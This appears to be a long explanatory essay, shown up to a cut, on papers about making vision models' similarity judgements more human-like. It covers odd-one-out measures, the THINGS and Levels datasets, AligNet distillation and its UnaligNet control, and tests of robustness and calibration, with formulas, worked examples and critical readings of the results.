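# The case for human-like representations in Thomas Unterthiner's papers

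## What the papers claim and how human-likeness is measured

Thomas Unterthiner is a machine learning researcher who has co-authored several papers on making computer vision models more reliable. These are the programs that sort photographs, identify plants and help steer cars. They are brittle, meaning that their accuracy drops, often sharply, on images that differ from their training images. They are also overconfident, giving high certainty to wrong answers. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) traces these problems partly to how the models organise concepts.

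They argue that models capture fine similarities, such as the one between two breeds of dog, but do much worse on broad ones. A dog and a fish look nothing alike, yet both are animals, and people organise their knowledge around facts of that kind. If this gap causes some of the models' failures, closing it should make the models more reliable. The authors raise this as an open question, and their experiments test it. *Nature* published the finished paper in November 2025.

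Unterthiner came to the question from building vision models. He and eleven others wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, the network design behind most large vision models today, including every model that the *Nature* project retrained. He was then at Google DeepMind, where he hosted the lead author, Lukas Muttenthaler, during Muttenthaler's first internship and helped to lead the project, according to its contribution statement. The corresponding authors are Muttenthaler, Klaus-Robert Müller and Andrew Lampinen. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey of the field that Unterthiner co-wrote, lists him as now at Helsing, a defence company. The papers are joint work, so the claims below belong to the group.

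### The terms of the claim

A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, a vector, which is the model's representation of the image. The vector is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions (768 for ViT-B, a mid-sized Vision Transformer), and images that the model treats as similar lie close together. In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), two sheep land near each other, while a sheep and a cake land far apart. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model and people agree on how similar things are to one another.

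An unmodified ViT-B, for example, places lizards oddly close to some plants and fruits because the photographs share texture, colour or background. This does little harm when the model only has to name the lizard, but it is a problem when the model has to use the lizard as an example of "animal" to recognise other animals.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model labels a thousand images with 80% confidence each, about 800 of the labels are correct, whereas an overconfident model might get only 600 right. People tend to be well calibrated when they judge visual similarity, which is one reason to hope that human-like structure would improve a model's calibration.

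Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The shift is small if a model learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and is then tested on a poodle. What the model learned about dogs still applies if it represents the poodle near the other dogs, but not if it represents the poodle near sheep because of its curly white fur.

### The odd-one-out measure

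Psychologists measure how similar two things are by asking people to compare them, because there is no true value to look up. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least with the other two. Picking the starfish from a fox, a cat and a starfish implies that the fox and the cat are the most similar pair.

For a model the same choice comes out of arithmetic on the three vectors. Take each pair of images, multiply their vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This is the dot product, and a larger value means greater similarity. The pair with the largest value stays together, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out. To see how clear-cut the choice was, the authors turn the three similarities into probabilities with a softmax, which raises *e* to each similarity and divides by the total:

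$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{12}} + e^{S_{13}} + e^{S_{23}}}$$

Here $S_{ab}$ is the similarity of images *a* and *b*, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that they form the closest pair.

Suppose the similarities are 2.0 for fox and cat, 0.5 for fox and starfish, and 0.3 for cat and starfish (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum, 10.39, gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. Fox and cat are the most probable pair, so the starfish is the odd one out. The model's uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). Entropy would be zero if one pair had all the probability and 1.10 if all three were equally likely, so fox and cat are clearly the preferred pair, but considerable uncertainty remains.

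Lampinen and Greff report that most people pick the starfish in this triplet, while most vision models pick the cat because they rely on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Swapping the first two similarities in the worked example produces the same error. The cat then becomes the odd one out with the same probability, 0.71, and the same entropy, so neither value would reveal the mistake.

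Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human one. Guessing gives one third. Accuracy depends only on which of the three similarities is largest, while entropy also depends on their size. Doubling all three numbers in the example leaves the choice unchanged but lowers the entropy to 0.32. This makes raw entropies from two models hard to compare, so the authors use ranks to test whether a model's entropy is higher on triplets that take people longer.

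Some of the same researchers have since documented a weakness in the task, which is that people's answers can depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart can pair with the canoe as a vehicle or with the dog as a picture of an animal. With a photograph of a deer as context, people pick the canoe as the odd one out. A model with one fixed vector per image gives the same answer in every context, and letting the similarities shift with context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%. Some of the disagreement between models and people therefore comes from which comparison a person had in mind.

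### What people agree on

People disagree with one another on these tasks, so a model's score means little without knowing how often people agree, a rate called the noise ceiling. THINGS, the public dataset behind much of this work, holds 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people over images of 1,854 objects, one image per object. Its designers drew the triplets of images at random, so most of them show three unrelated things and test broad similarity. The reported noise ceiling for THINGS is 66.67%, but the figure depends on how it is computed. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) scores models on the same dataset against a published test-retest figure of 86.3%.

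Because THINGS mixes so few fine comparisons in with the broad ones, Muttenthaler's group collected a dataset of its own, Levels. The images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet is heavy on dogs and birds, so the authors first grouped its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those. They recruited 508 people online and kept 473 after dropping those who failed attention checks, missed too many trials or did not finish. Each triplet went to five people. Levels has three kinds:

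- coarse-grained triplets, with images from three different categories
- fine-grained triplets, with three images from the same category
- class-boundary triplets, with two images from one category and one from another

The ceiling is how often one person's answer matches the majority of the other four, with each person held out in turn. It is 61.92% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained ones and 89.21% for class-boundary ones.

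The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can score above it by matching the majority choice more reliably than individual people do. Suppose four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. The held-out answer then matches the majority 80% of the time. A model is scored against the majority choice, so it gets 100% on that triplet if it picks the starfish.

### How unmodified models score

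The scores below are odd-one-out accuracies on Levels, in per cent, from the preprint's supplementary tables.

| Model | What it learned from | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 40.08 | 51.30 | 92.23 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 36.10 | 46.04 | 88.73 |
| ViT-L | class labels | 35.45 | 40.75 | 93.67 |
| CapPa ViT-B | writing captions | 42.99 | 49.36 | 70.37 |
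| SigLIP ViT-B | matching images to text | 46.88 | 53.44 | 81.96 |
| SigLIP So400m | matching images to text | 50.24 | 57.27 | 90.42 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | images alone | 52.44 | 62.92 | 90.09 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | images alone | 57.38 | 57.72 | 89.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | text and images | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text and images | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| *Agreement among people* | | *61.92* | *65.92* | *89.21* |

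(The preprint's main text starts the coarse-grained range at 36.09%, ViT-B's score, which leaves out the lower result for ViT-L.)

ViT-L has the best class-boundary score in the table but is barely above chance on broad relations. Among the three models trained on class labels, the coarse-grained score also falls as model size increases. Learning to separate classes evidently teaches a model very little about which classes belong together.

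The contrast between fine and broad similarity is weaker than the hypothesis implies. Seven of the eight vision models fall further short of human agreement on coarse-grained triplets than on fine-grained ones, but the average shortfalls are close, at 16.7 and 13.6 points. DINOv2 falls further short on the fine-grained triplets. Unmodified models tell categories apart well, but Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that most of them match people poorly on fine distinctions too.

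Gemini 2.5 Pro presents a different complication. It is a general multimodal language model with no special training on human similarity judgements, yet it scores within a point of human agreement on coarse-grained triplets. The authors stress that it still scores below their retrained models. The scores are also not fully comparable, because the authors asked Gemini in words which image was least similar, whereas they calculated the other scores directly from the models' vectors.

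Unmodified models also track human uncertainty poorly. People took a median of 2.04 seconds on class-boundary triplets, 3.07 on fine-grained ones and 3.25 on coarse-grained ones, and they were slower on triplets where they disagreed more. The rank correlation between a model's entropy and human response time ranged from −0.014 to 0.184 on coarse-grained triplets and from 0.208 to 0.432 on class-boundary ones. This test is related to calibration, but it compares a model's uncertainty with people's hesitation rather than with the model's accuracy.

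The authors suggest that training leaves out the broad relations because common objectives mainly reward telling close matches apart. These objectives reward a model for separating a poodle from a terrier, but not for placing both nearer to a fish than to a truck. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) fits that explanation, as its title suggests. So does a result in the *Nature* group's supplement, though the group interprets it the opposite way. The group compared four older networks in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on Ecoset, an image collection with 565 classes. They conclude that the Ecoset versions match people less well in most settings, and attribute this to ImageNet's larger number of classes. But in their table, the Ecoset versions match people better in six of the twelve comparisons, and in three of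 the four on coarse-grained triplets.

### Newer evidence

Work from 2026 suggests that models often contain the broad structure, mixed with much else. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how similar 22,248 THINGS photographs are to one another in each of 162 models. They broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, roughly themes along which the images vary, and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurs in the other models. The widely shared dimensions mostly group images by what they show, such as animals or food. Human raters could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions.

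The half of each model's dimensions that was more widely shared with other models predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, and the other half 37%, with guessing at 33%. Both scores are low, and the gap is modest. The idiosyncratic dimensions shape a model's overall similarities as much as the shared ones do, which would help explain why whole-vector scores are so poor. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how much it had in common with the others.

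*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision transformers, including DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on Levels and THINGS. The models again generally matched people less well on broad similarity than on fine similarity. Models that matched people better on THINGS also had internal features that volunteers found easier to locate in a new image (rank correlation 0.84). With only six models, this result is suggestive at best, and the corresponding correlation for coarse-grained Levels triplets (0.71) was not statistically significant.

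In an *iScience* study, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories (reported in Südostschweiz: *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). Some versions were plain black silhouettes, while others kept the texture but destroyed the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks did clearly worse than people on silhouettes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) similarly finds that people rely heavily on shape, while networks lean towards texture.

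Athreya and Malladi got a different result on silhouettes. Of their 45 models, 34 named the objects more accurately than the human observers. Their set included 23 closed commercial systems, and they gave the 15 pure vision models a simple classifier fitted to the task, which may account for some of the difference. So it is no longer true in general that AI cannot recognise shapes. But only four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, made mistakes on the same images as people about as consistently as people do with one another.

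The closed systems also did well on THINGS triplets, where ten of them beat the best pure vision model, but seven small open models that answer in text did no better than guessing by position. The newest figures come from *Aligned Machine* (2026), a November benchmark of models that turn images and text into vectors. The multimodal models agreed with people on only 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images.

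How human-like a model looks also depends on the test. Athreya and Malladi ranked models on four tasks, and the rank correlations between the orderings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the best unmodified vision model on THINGS in the *Nature* group's tables, but in Athreya and Malladi's tests it was the best pure vision model at grouping colours and only middling on THINGS.

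## How to give a vision model human-like representations

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to make two models' similarities more human in the most obvious way, by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on the THINGS choices. They did this with DINOv1 and SigLIP ViT-B under many training settings. In almost every run, fine-tuning lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which they measured by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen model's vectors with one labelled image per class. The fine-tuned models also matched people less well on THINGS itself than models trained with AligNet, the method the group settled on.

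THINGS has millions of human choices but only 1,854 images. Lampinen and Greff say this is why a large model trained on it overfits to those images and loses skills it had before. AligNet avoids this by carefully fitting one model, the teacher, to the human choices and using it to produce millions of similar judgements about new images. Other models, the students, then learn from those judgements.

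### Fitting the teacher

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large model that learned by matching images to text. The researchers freeze it, which means that none of its weights change, and fit an affine map on top:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the model's 1,152-entry vector for an image, and $x'$ is the adjusted vector. $W$ is a 1,152-by-1,152 matrix that mixes and rescales the entries, and $b$ is a fixed offset.

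$W$ alone has 1.3 million entries, so fitting it with only 1,854 images can easily go wrong. It did in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of AligNet that Unterthiner did not work on. The paper fitted such a map to CLIP ViT-L, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, with only a general penalty on large entries in $W$. Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 46.71% to 60.13%, but the map disrupted the fine detail of the representations. Only 12.2% of test images kept their nearest neighbour, and average accuracy with five labelled images per class fell from 67.71% to 47.62%.

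Their remedy was the gLocal transform, short for global-local. One penalty keeps $W$ close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and another, computed on ImageNet images, discourages changes in which images lie close together. With this transform, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour and five-shot accuracy rose to 69.91%, while accuracy on THINGS was almost as high as before, at 60.05%. The identity penalty alone preserved 73.7% of nearest neighbours, so it accounts for most of the preservation.

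AligNet's teacher keeps the identity penalty and drops the other one:

$$\min_{W,b}\; L_{\text{soft}} + \lambda \left\| W - \Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} W_{jj}\Big) I \right\|_F^2$$

$L_{\text{soft}}$ is the mismatch with human choices, $I$ is the identity matrix, $p$ is 1,152, and the term in large brackets is the average of $W$'s diagonal entries. The notation $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When $W$ is a multiple of the identity, the penalty is zero, and $W$ stretches every vector by the same factor, which leaves the neighbours unchanged. The penalty grows as $W$ moves away from that form.

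The other change from gLocal is the use of soft targets, hence the "soft" in $L_{\text{soft}}$. A soft target estimates how answers to a triplet would split among the three possible pairs. In the THINGS training data, only one person answered each triplet, and a hard target treats that answer as certain by giving the chosen pair a probability of 1. If the true split for the fox, cat and starfish were 71% to 16% to 13%, hard targets would penalise a map on every single answer, even if it gave exactly those probabilities.

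The estimates come from VICE, a statistical model of human choices that Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) introduced. VICE can estimate a split from single answers because the same objects recur in many triplets. It gives each object a few dozen non-negative scores, on dimensions that reflect properties such as category, function or colour, with an uncertainty for each score. For each triplet, the AligNet researchers draw 50 versions of the scores from within those uncertainties, turn each version into three probabilities with a softmax, and average them.

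VICE's own test used 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each. VICE predicted 63.8% of the choices, against an estimated upper bound of 67.3%. Its probabilities were also much closer than guessing to how people's answers were split (a divergence of 0.100 against 0.366, where zero is a perfect match). The answers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, so "human" has a fairly narrow meaning here.

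The map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%. On Levels, the soft-target map did at least as well as gLocal at matching people and at tracking their disagreements.

Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* that image-and-text models match people best on broad categories. But in the later *Nature* tables, unmodified DINOv2 beats SigLIP-So400m on THINGS by seven points. After each model gets the same kind of map, SigLIP leads by 61.70% to 60.51%. A model's raw similarities are evidently a poor guide to how much human-like structure a simple map can recover from it.

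### Making ten million judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues next run the teacher on the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet and sort the adjusted vectors into 500 clusters with *k*-means. *K*-means assigns each image to the nearest of 500 centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats until the clusters barely change. To make a triplet, the researchers draw two images from one cluster and one from another. They put the teacher's three similarities through a softmax to get the triplet's label. They stopped at ten million triplets because more brought no gain.

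The choice of triplets matters a lot. Three images drawn at random from ImageNet almost always come from three different classes, and students trained on such triplets had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy. Using ImageNet's class labels instead of the teacher's clusters made virtually no difference. So the benefit seems to come from contrasting two related images with an unrelated one, and the clusters' only advantage seems to be that they don't require labels.

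The quantity of data matters less. Students kept most of their one-shot gain with a hundredth of the images, or a hundredth of the triplets. This suggests that a shortage of images, the usual explanation, may not fully explain why direct fine-tuning fails, because a hundredth of ImageNet is about 13,000 images, only seven times as many as THINGS has. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise this problem and suggest two other possible causes: THINGS uses random triplets, and its choices are hard labels. Their experiments do not separate these causes from the shortage of images.

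### Training the students

A student produces three similarities of its own for each triplet, and training adjusts all of its weights so that its probabilities approach the teacher's. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_{sk}\,\ln\frac{p_{sk}}{q_{sk}}, \qquad q_{sk} = \frac{e^{S_{sk}/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{3} e^{S_{sm}/\tau}}$$

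$B$ is the number of triplets in a training batch, $s$ counts through them, and $k$ counts through the three pairs in each (as does $m$ in the sum). $p_{sk}$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q_{sk}$ the student's. $S_{sk}$ is the dot product of the student's vectors for that pair, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the softmax. (The formula in *Nature* has a stray minus sign in front; the preprint has the correct form.)

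Take the fox, cat and starfish again. Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat 0.71, fox and starfish 0.16, and cat and starfish 0.13. The student gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, which makes the fox its odd one out. The three terms are

$$0.71\ln\frac{0.71}{0.30} + 0.16\ln\frac{0.16}{0.30} + 0.13\ln\frac{0.13}{0.40} = 0.612 - 0.101 - 0.146 = 0.365 \text{ nats.}$$

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, the loss drops to 0.026. It reaches zero only when all three match the teacher's, so the loss would also be above zero if the student gave the starfish a probability of 1.

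The temperature is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student, a value the researchers found by trial. The student needs a high temperature because dot products of vectors with hundreds of entries can differ by tens of units. At a temperature of 100, a gap of 29 gives odds of about 4 to 3, like the student's 0.40 and 0.30 above. At a temperature of 1, the same gap would give odds of trillions to one, so the student's probabilities could hardly show any uncertainty.

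A second term discourages the student from drifting too far from its starting point:

$$\min_{\theta^\dagger}\; L(\theta^\dagger) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta^* - \theta^\dagger \rVert_2^2$$

$\theta^*$ stands for all the student's weights before fine-tuning and $\theta^\dagger$ for the weights after it. The double bars give the squared distance between the two, which is the sum of the squared differences in each weight. $\lambda$ again sets the strength of the penalty. Like the identity penalty on the teacher's map, this penalty protects what the model has already learned, but it applies to the whole network.

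Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B without that prior knowledge, starting from random weights and using AligNet for a million steps. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as often as the pretrained students did, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, against 56% for the pretrained SigLIP model of the same size. A network can learn from AligNet which things belong together, but not much of the detail needed to tell a thousand classes apart.

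### How human-like the students become

The researchers also fitted a map of the same kind as the teacher's directly to each student, keeping the student's weights frozen. The table gives odd-one-out accuracies (%) on Levels for the unmodified models, the map alone and full AligNet training.

| Model | Coarse: original | Coarse: map only | Coarse: AligNet | Fine: original | Fine: map only | Fine: AligNet |
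|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08 | 46.29 | 67.09 | 51.30 | 43.41 | 58.93 |
| ViT-B | 36.10 | 40.96 | 67.72 | 46.04 | 42.66 | 60.02 |
| ViT-L | 35.45 | 41.84 | 68.60 | 40.75 | 39.34 | 59.51 |
| CapPa ViT-B | 42.99 | 66.73 | 66.06 | 49.36 | 53.07 | 60.21 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 52.44 | 57.82 | 65.70 | 62.92 | 60.91 | 62.92 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38 | 66.09 | 68.56 | 57.72 | 55.72 | 62.24 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88 | 68.17 | 68.47 | 53.44 | 57.71 | 60.94 |
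| Teacher | 50.24 | 68.03 | – | 57.27 | 58.86 | – |
| *Agreement among people* | *61.92* | | | *65.92* | | |

After AligNet training, every student scores between 65.70% and 68.60% on coarse-grained triplets. These scores exceed the 61.92% agreement among people, which is possible because models are scored against the majority answer. ViT-L goes from the worst score to the best.

For SigLIP and CapPa, the linear map alone produces nearly all of the improvement on coarse-grained triplets. Their vectors already contained the broad categories, so reweighting was enough to bring them out. For the three models trained on class labels, the map adds at most 6.4 points, while AligNet adds 27 to 33. In 2023, gLocal likewise brought little benefit to ImageNet-trained models on most tasks, and Muttenthaler and colleagues conjectured that such models might lack the concepts people use. AligNet's main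 practical advance over gLocal is that it retrains the whole network, which can build structure that a linear map cannot recover.

Fine-grained accuracy also improves for every student except DINOv1, which is unchanged. All the students remain below human agreement on these triplets. The improvement is surprising because the THINGS choices contain few fine comparisons, and the map alone lowers the score for five of the seven students. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the broad human structure combines usefully with the fine structure already in the teacher. Much of the gain may come from copying a stronger model, since ViT-B gains 11 of its 14 points even with a teacher that was never fitted to human choices. On class-boundary triplets, where most models were already good, all the students score between 93% and 94.3%.

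The students' uncertainty also follows human hesitation more closely. On coarse-grained triplets, its rank correlation with response times rises from at most 0.184 to between 0.479 and 0.506 according to the paper's main text, though the supplement gives a figure close to 0.4.

AligNet helps more with some categories than others. In an older dataset, people had rated the similarity of pairs of images within a single category. AligNet improved the match with these ratings for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The authors suspect that THINGS is more informative about animals and cars. If so, the method can extend human judgements to new images of familiar kinds of thing, but it cannot make up for a lack of human data on other kinds.

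### How the categories move

To see what training does to the representations, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how the distance between pairs of ImageNet images changed. Training tends to inflate all distances, so they expressed each change relative to the average change, in standard deviations. The estimates for ViT-B follow the category hierarchy closely:

| Relation between the two images | Example | Relative change in distance |
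|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | two golden retrievers | −1.73 |
| Same everyday category | golden retriever and poodle | −1.51 |
| Same broad category | poodle and owl | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories | owl and truck | +0.40 |

After alignment, ViT-B places lizards near other animals instead of near plants and fruits. Representations of living things move closer together, those of non-living things do so to a lesser extent, and the two groups move apart. The changes are smaller in DINOv2, whose representations were already better organised.

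They also grow from the early layers to the late layers, as one would expect from a loss that acts only on the final vector. When the researchers tested the first five layers on how similar small, distorted image patches look, scores changed by less than two percentage points in either direction.

The hierarchy reached the students through the teacher, both in the clusters that determined the triplets and in the probabilities attached to them. Lampinen and Greff stress that no one explicitly trained the students on a hierarchy, which is true in the sense that the students never received a category tree. The students also end up organised much like one another, whatever their original training, as you would expect of models that have all copied the same teacher.

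## How to test whether human-likeness makes a model more reliable

AligNet training makes a model's similarities more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether it also makes the model more reliable, mostly by comparing the accuracy of linear probes before and after AligNet.

### Learning from one example

The hardest test gives the probe a single labelled image per class. The researchers ran it on four models and ten datasets, including birds, flowers, pets, textures and scenes. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases, and the overall gain was statistically significant (p < 0.05). DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. With ten labelled images per class, the average gain increased with model size, from 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S to 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

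Seeing more of ImageNet can't be the whole explanation for the students' improvement, even though all the AligNet triplets use ImageNet photographs. Models that had already trained on ImageNet also got better at one-shot classification of ImageNet.

In *Nature*, Muttenthaler and colleagues also mention benefits from combining AligNet with other few-shot methods. The preprint's supplement gives indirect evidence. The older gLocal map improved one such method, Tip-Adapter, by 6% to 19% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The researchers infer that AligNet would help too, but report no test of the combination.

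### Shifted and difficult images

BREEDS, a group of four benchmarks, tests distribution shift directly. The probe learns a class such as "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others, such as poodles. AligNet improved accuracy on all four benchmarks for every model in the main comparison, and the weakest models improved most. Even the teacher, SigLIP-So400m, improved a little after training on AligNet.

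The shift is milder than it looks because BREEDS takes its classes from ImageNet, which is also the source of AligNet's images. The poodles are new to the probe, but the student has already learned from the teacher to group ImageNet's poodles with other dogs. This may be why the network trained on AligNet from random weights matched the pretrained students on two of the four benchmarks, despite its poor one-shot accuracy. A stricter test would use kinds of animal that are not in ImageNet.

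The researchers also trained probes on ImageNet and tested them on harder or altered versions of it. AligNet raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across all models and test sets.

| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | natural photographs that models tend to get wrong | 5.6 |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur and other corruption | 1.8 |
| ImageNet ReaL | corrected labels | 1.5 |
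| ImageNet-R | sketches, sculptures and drawings | 1.4 |

The clearest result was on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs called "adversarial" because they fool models. Every model in the main comparison improved on it, by up to 9.5 points.

The results on corrupted images and artistic renditions were mixed, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse at both. The authors think that AligNet gives models clearer concepts, but that clearer concepts don't help much when blur or an unusual drawing style causes the mistake. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained nothing or lost accuracy on the ImageNet variants, although it improved in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests. AligNet may therefore help the best current models less. The authors suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a stronger teacher, but leave that to future work.

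### The comparison with adversarial training

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet's robustness gains as comparable to those of the best methods designed for the purpose. Their main comparison is with adversarial training, in which developers make small changes to the training images, chosen to confuse the model, and train it to classify them correctly anyway. These are some of the accuracies (%) they list for ViT-B models:

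| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-B | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| With adversarial training | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| CLIP | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Plain ViT-B with AligNet | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

Both AligNet and the plain model beat adversarial training on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on that test by 2.5 points, so it is a poor baseline there. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training scores about ten points higher than the plain model with AligNet.

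A bigger problem is that the ImageNet-C scores may not be comparable. AligNet appears to more than double the plain model's score, from 34.3% to 72.3%, yet the same supplement reports an average gain on ImageNet-C of 1.8 points. The first three rows come from an earlier survey by other researchers, who seem to have trained or scored their models differently. If so, the table can't show whether the methods perform equally well. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, which adversarial training is meant to withstand.

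### The UnaligNet control

AligNet's gains could come mostly from copying SigLIP-So400m, a larger and stronger model than most of the student models, rather than from the human data. To check this, the researchers made UnaligNet using the same procedure but without the map fitted to human choices. Any advantage of AligNet over UnaligNet should therefore come from the human data.

For agreement with people, the human data clearly matters. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy (%) on the coarse-grained Levels triplets.

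| Model | Original | UnaligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08 | 58.82 | 67.09 |
| ViT-B | 36.10 | 56.15 | 67.72 |
| ViT-L | 35.45 | 57.75 | 68.60 |
| CapPa ViT-B | 42.99 | 53.55 | 66.06 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 52.44 | 55.86 | 65.70 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38 | 49.37 | 68.56 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88 | 51.72 | 68.47 |

ViT-B gains 20 points from the unaligned teacher and another 12 from the human data. DINOv2 loses 8 points with the unaligned teacher but ends up 11 points above its original score with the aligned one. The unaligned teacher scores only 50.24%, so DINOv2 was copying a model less human-like than itself. This can't fully explain the loss, because DINOv1 was also copying a model less human-like than itself and improved slightly.

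The human data matters much less for one-shot accuracy. AligNet beat UnaligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage (p < 0.01). The gap between them was much smaller than the gap between AligNet and the original models. The authors conclude that the one-shot gains come in large part from the teacher and how the students copy it.

Neither the preprint with its supplement nor the *Nature* article reports results on BREEDS or ImageNet-A for UnaligNet, the control needed to test the robustness claims. The gains on those benchmarks may therefore come from the human data, the stronger teacher or both.

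Some students outperform the teacher on one of the BREEDS benchmarks, which the authors take as a hint that the human data matters more there than the teacher does. The Levels results weaken this argument. Six of the seven students trained on UnaligNet score higher on coarse-grained triplets than the unaligned teacher they copied, so a student can overtake its teacher without any human data. The teacher's improvement on BREEDS is better evidence, since it could hardly have come from copying a stronger model. However, the training procedure might have helped even without the human data.

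The researchers also used human ratings to compare the two versions of ViT-B, AligNet and UnaligNet. Within each ImageNet category, they looked for pairs of images that were much more similar in one version than in the other. They kept the 100 pairs with the largest differences in each direction and asked 49 people to rate how similar their content was from 1 to 5, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.641 and with UnaligNet's at −0.122, which is not significantly different from zero. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were more similar in AligNet.

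UnaligNet seems to separate images by colour and style, for instance placing a black-and-white photograph far from a colour photograph of the same kind of object. The test exaggerates how much the two versions differ overall because it uses only their largest disagreements. Its instructions also favoured a model that groups images by content. The test is still good evidence that human data changes what the model treats as similar, even within a category, but it doesn't measure whether the model makes fewer mistakes as a result.

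### Response times and calibration

The human data also helps a model's uncertainty correlate with human response times. UnaligNet raised this correlation less than AligNet did for ViT-B and SigLIP, and lowered it for DINOv2 on all three kinds of triplet.

A model's uncertainty can closely track human hesitation even when the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model is 99% confident on triplets that people find easy but right on only 80% of them, and 90% confident on triplets that people find hard but right on only 50%. It is less confident on the triplets where people hesitate, but it is overconfident on both kinds.

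The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, and $n$ is the total. $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. If each kind of triplet made up half of the predictions above, the error would be 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 0.30.

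Muttenthaler and colleagues report no calibration error for AligNet in the *Nature* article, and the preprint and its supplement don't report one either.

### Odd-k-out learning

The group's direct evidence on calibration comes from an earlier paper, which Unterthiner also co-wrote. Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, trained image classifiers on small sets of images instead of on single ones. They call the method odd-*k*-out learning, where *k* is the number of images that don't belong. In the main experiments *k* is 1, so each set is a triplet:

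1. Pick a class at random and take two images from it, then add one image from another class.
2. Let the network give each image a list of scores, one per class.
3. Add the three lists together and turn the totals into probabilities with a softmax.
4. Train the network to give a high probability to the class of the matching pair.

After training, the network classifies single images in the normal way.

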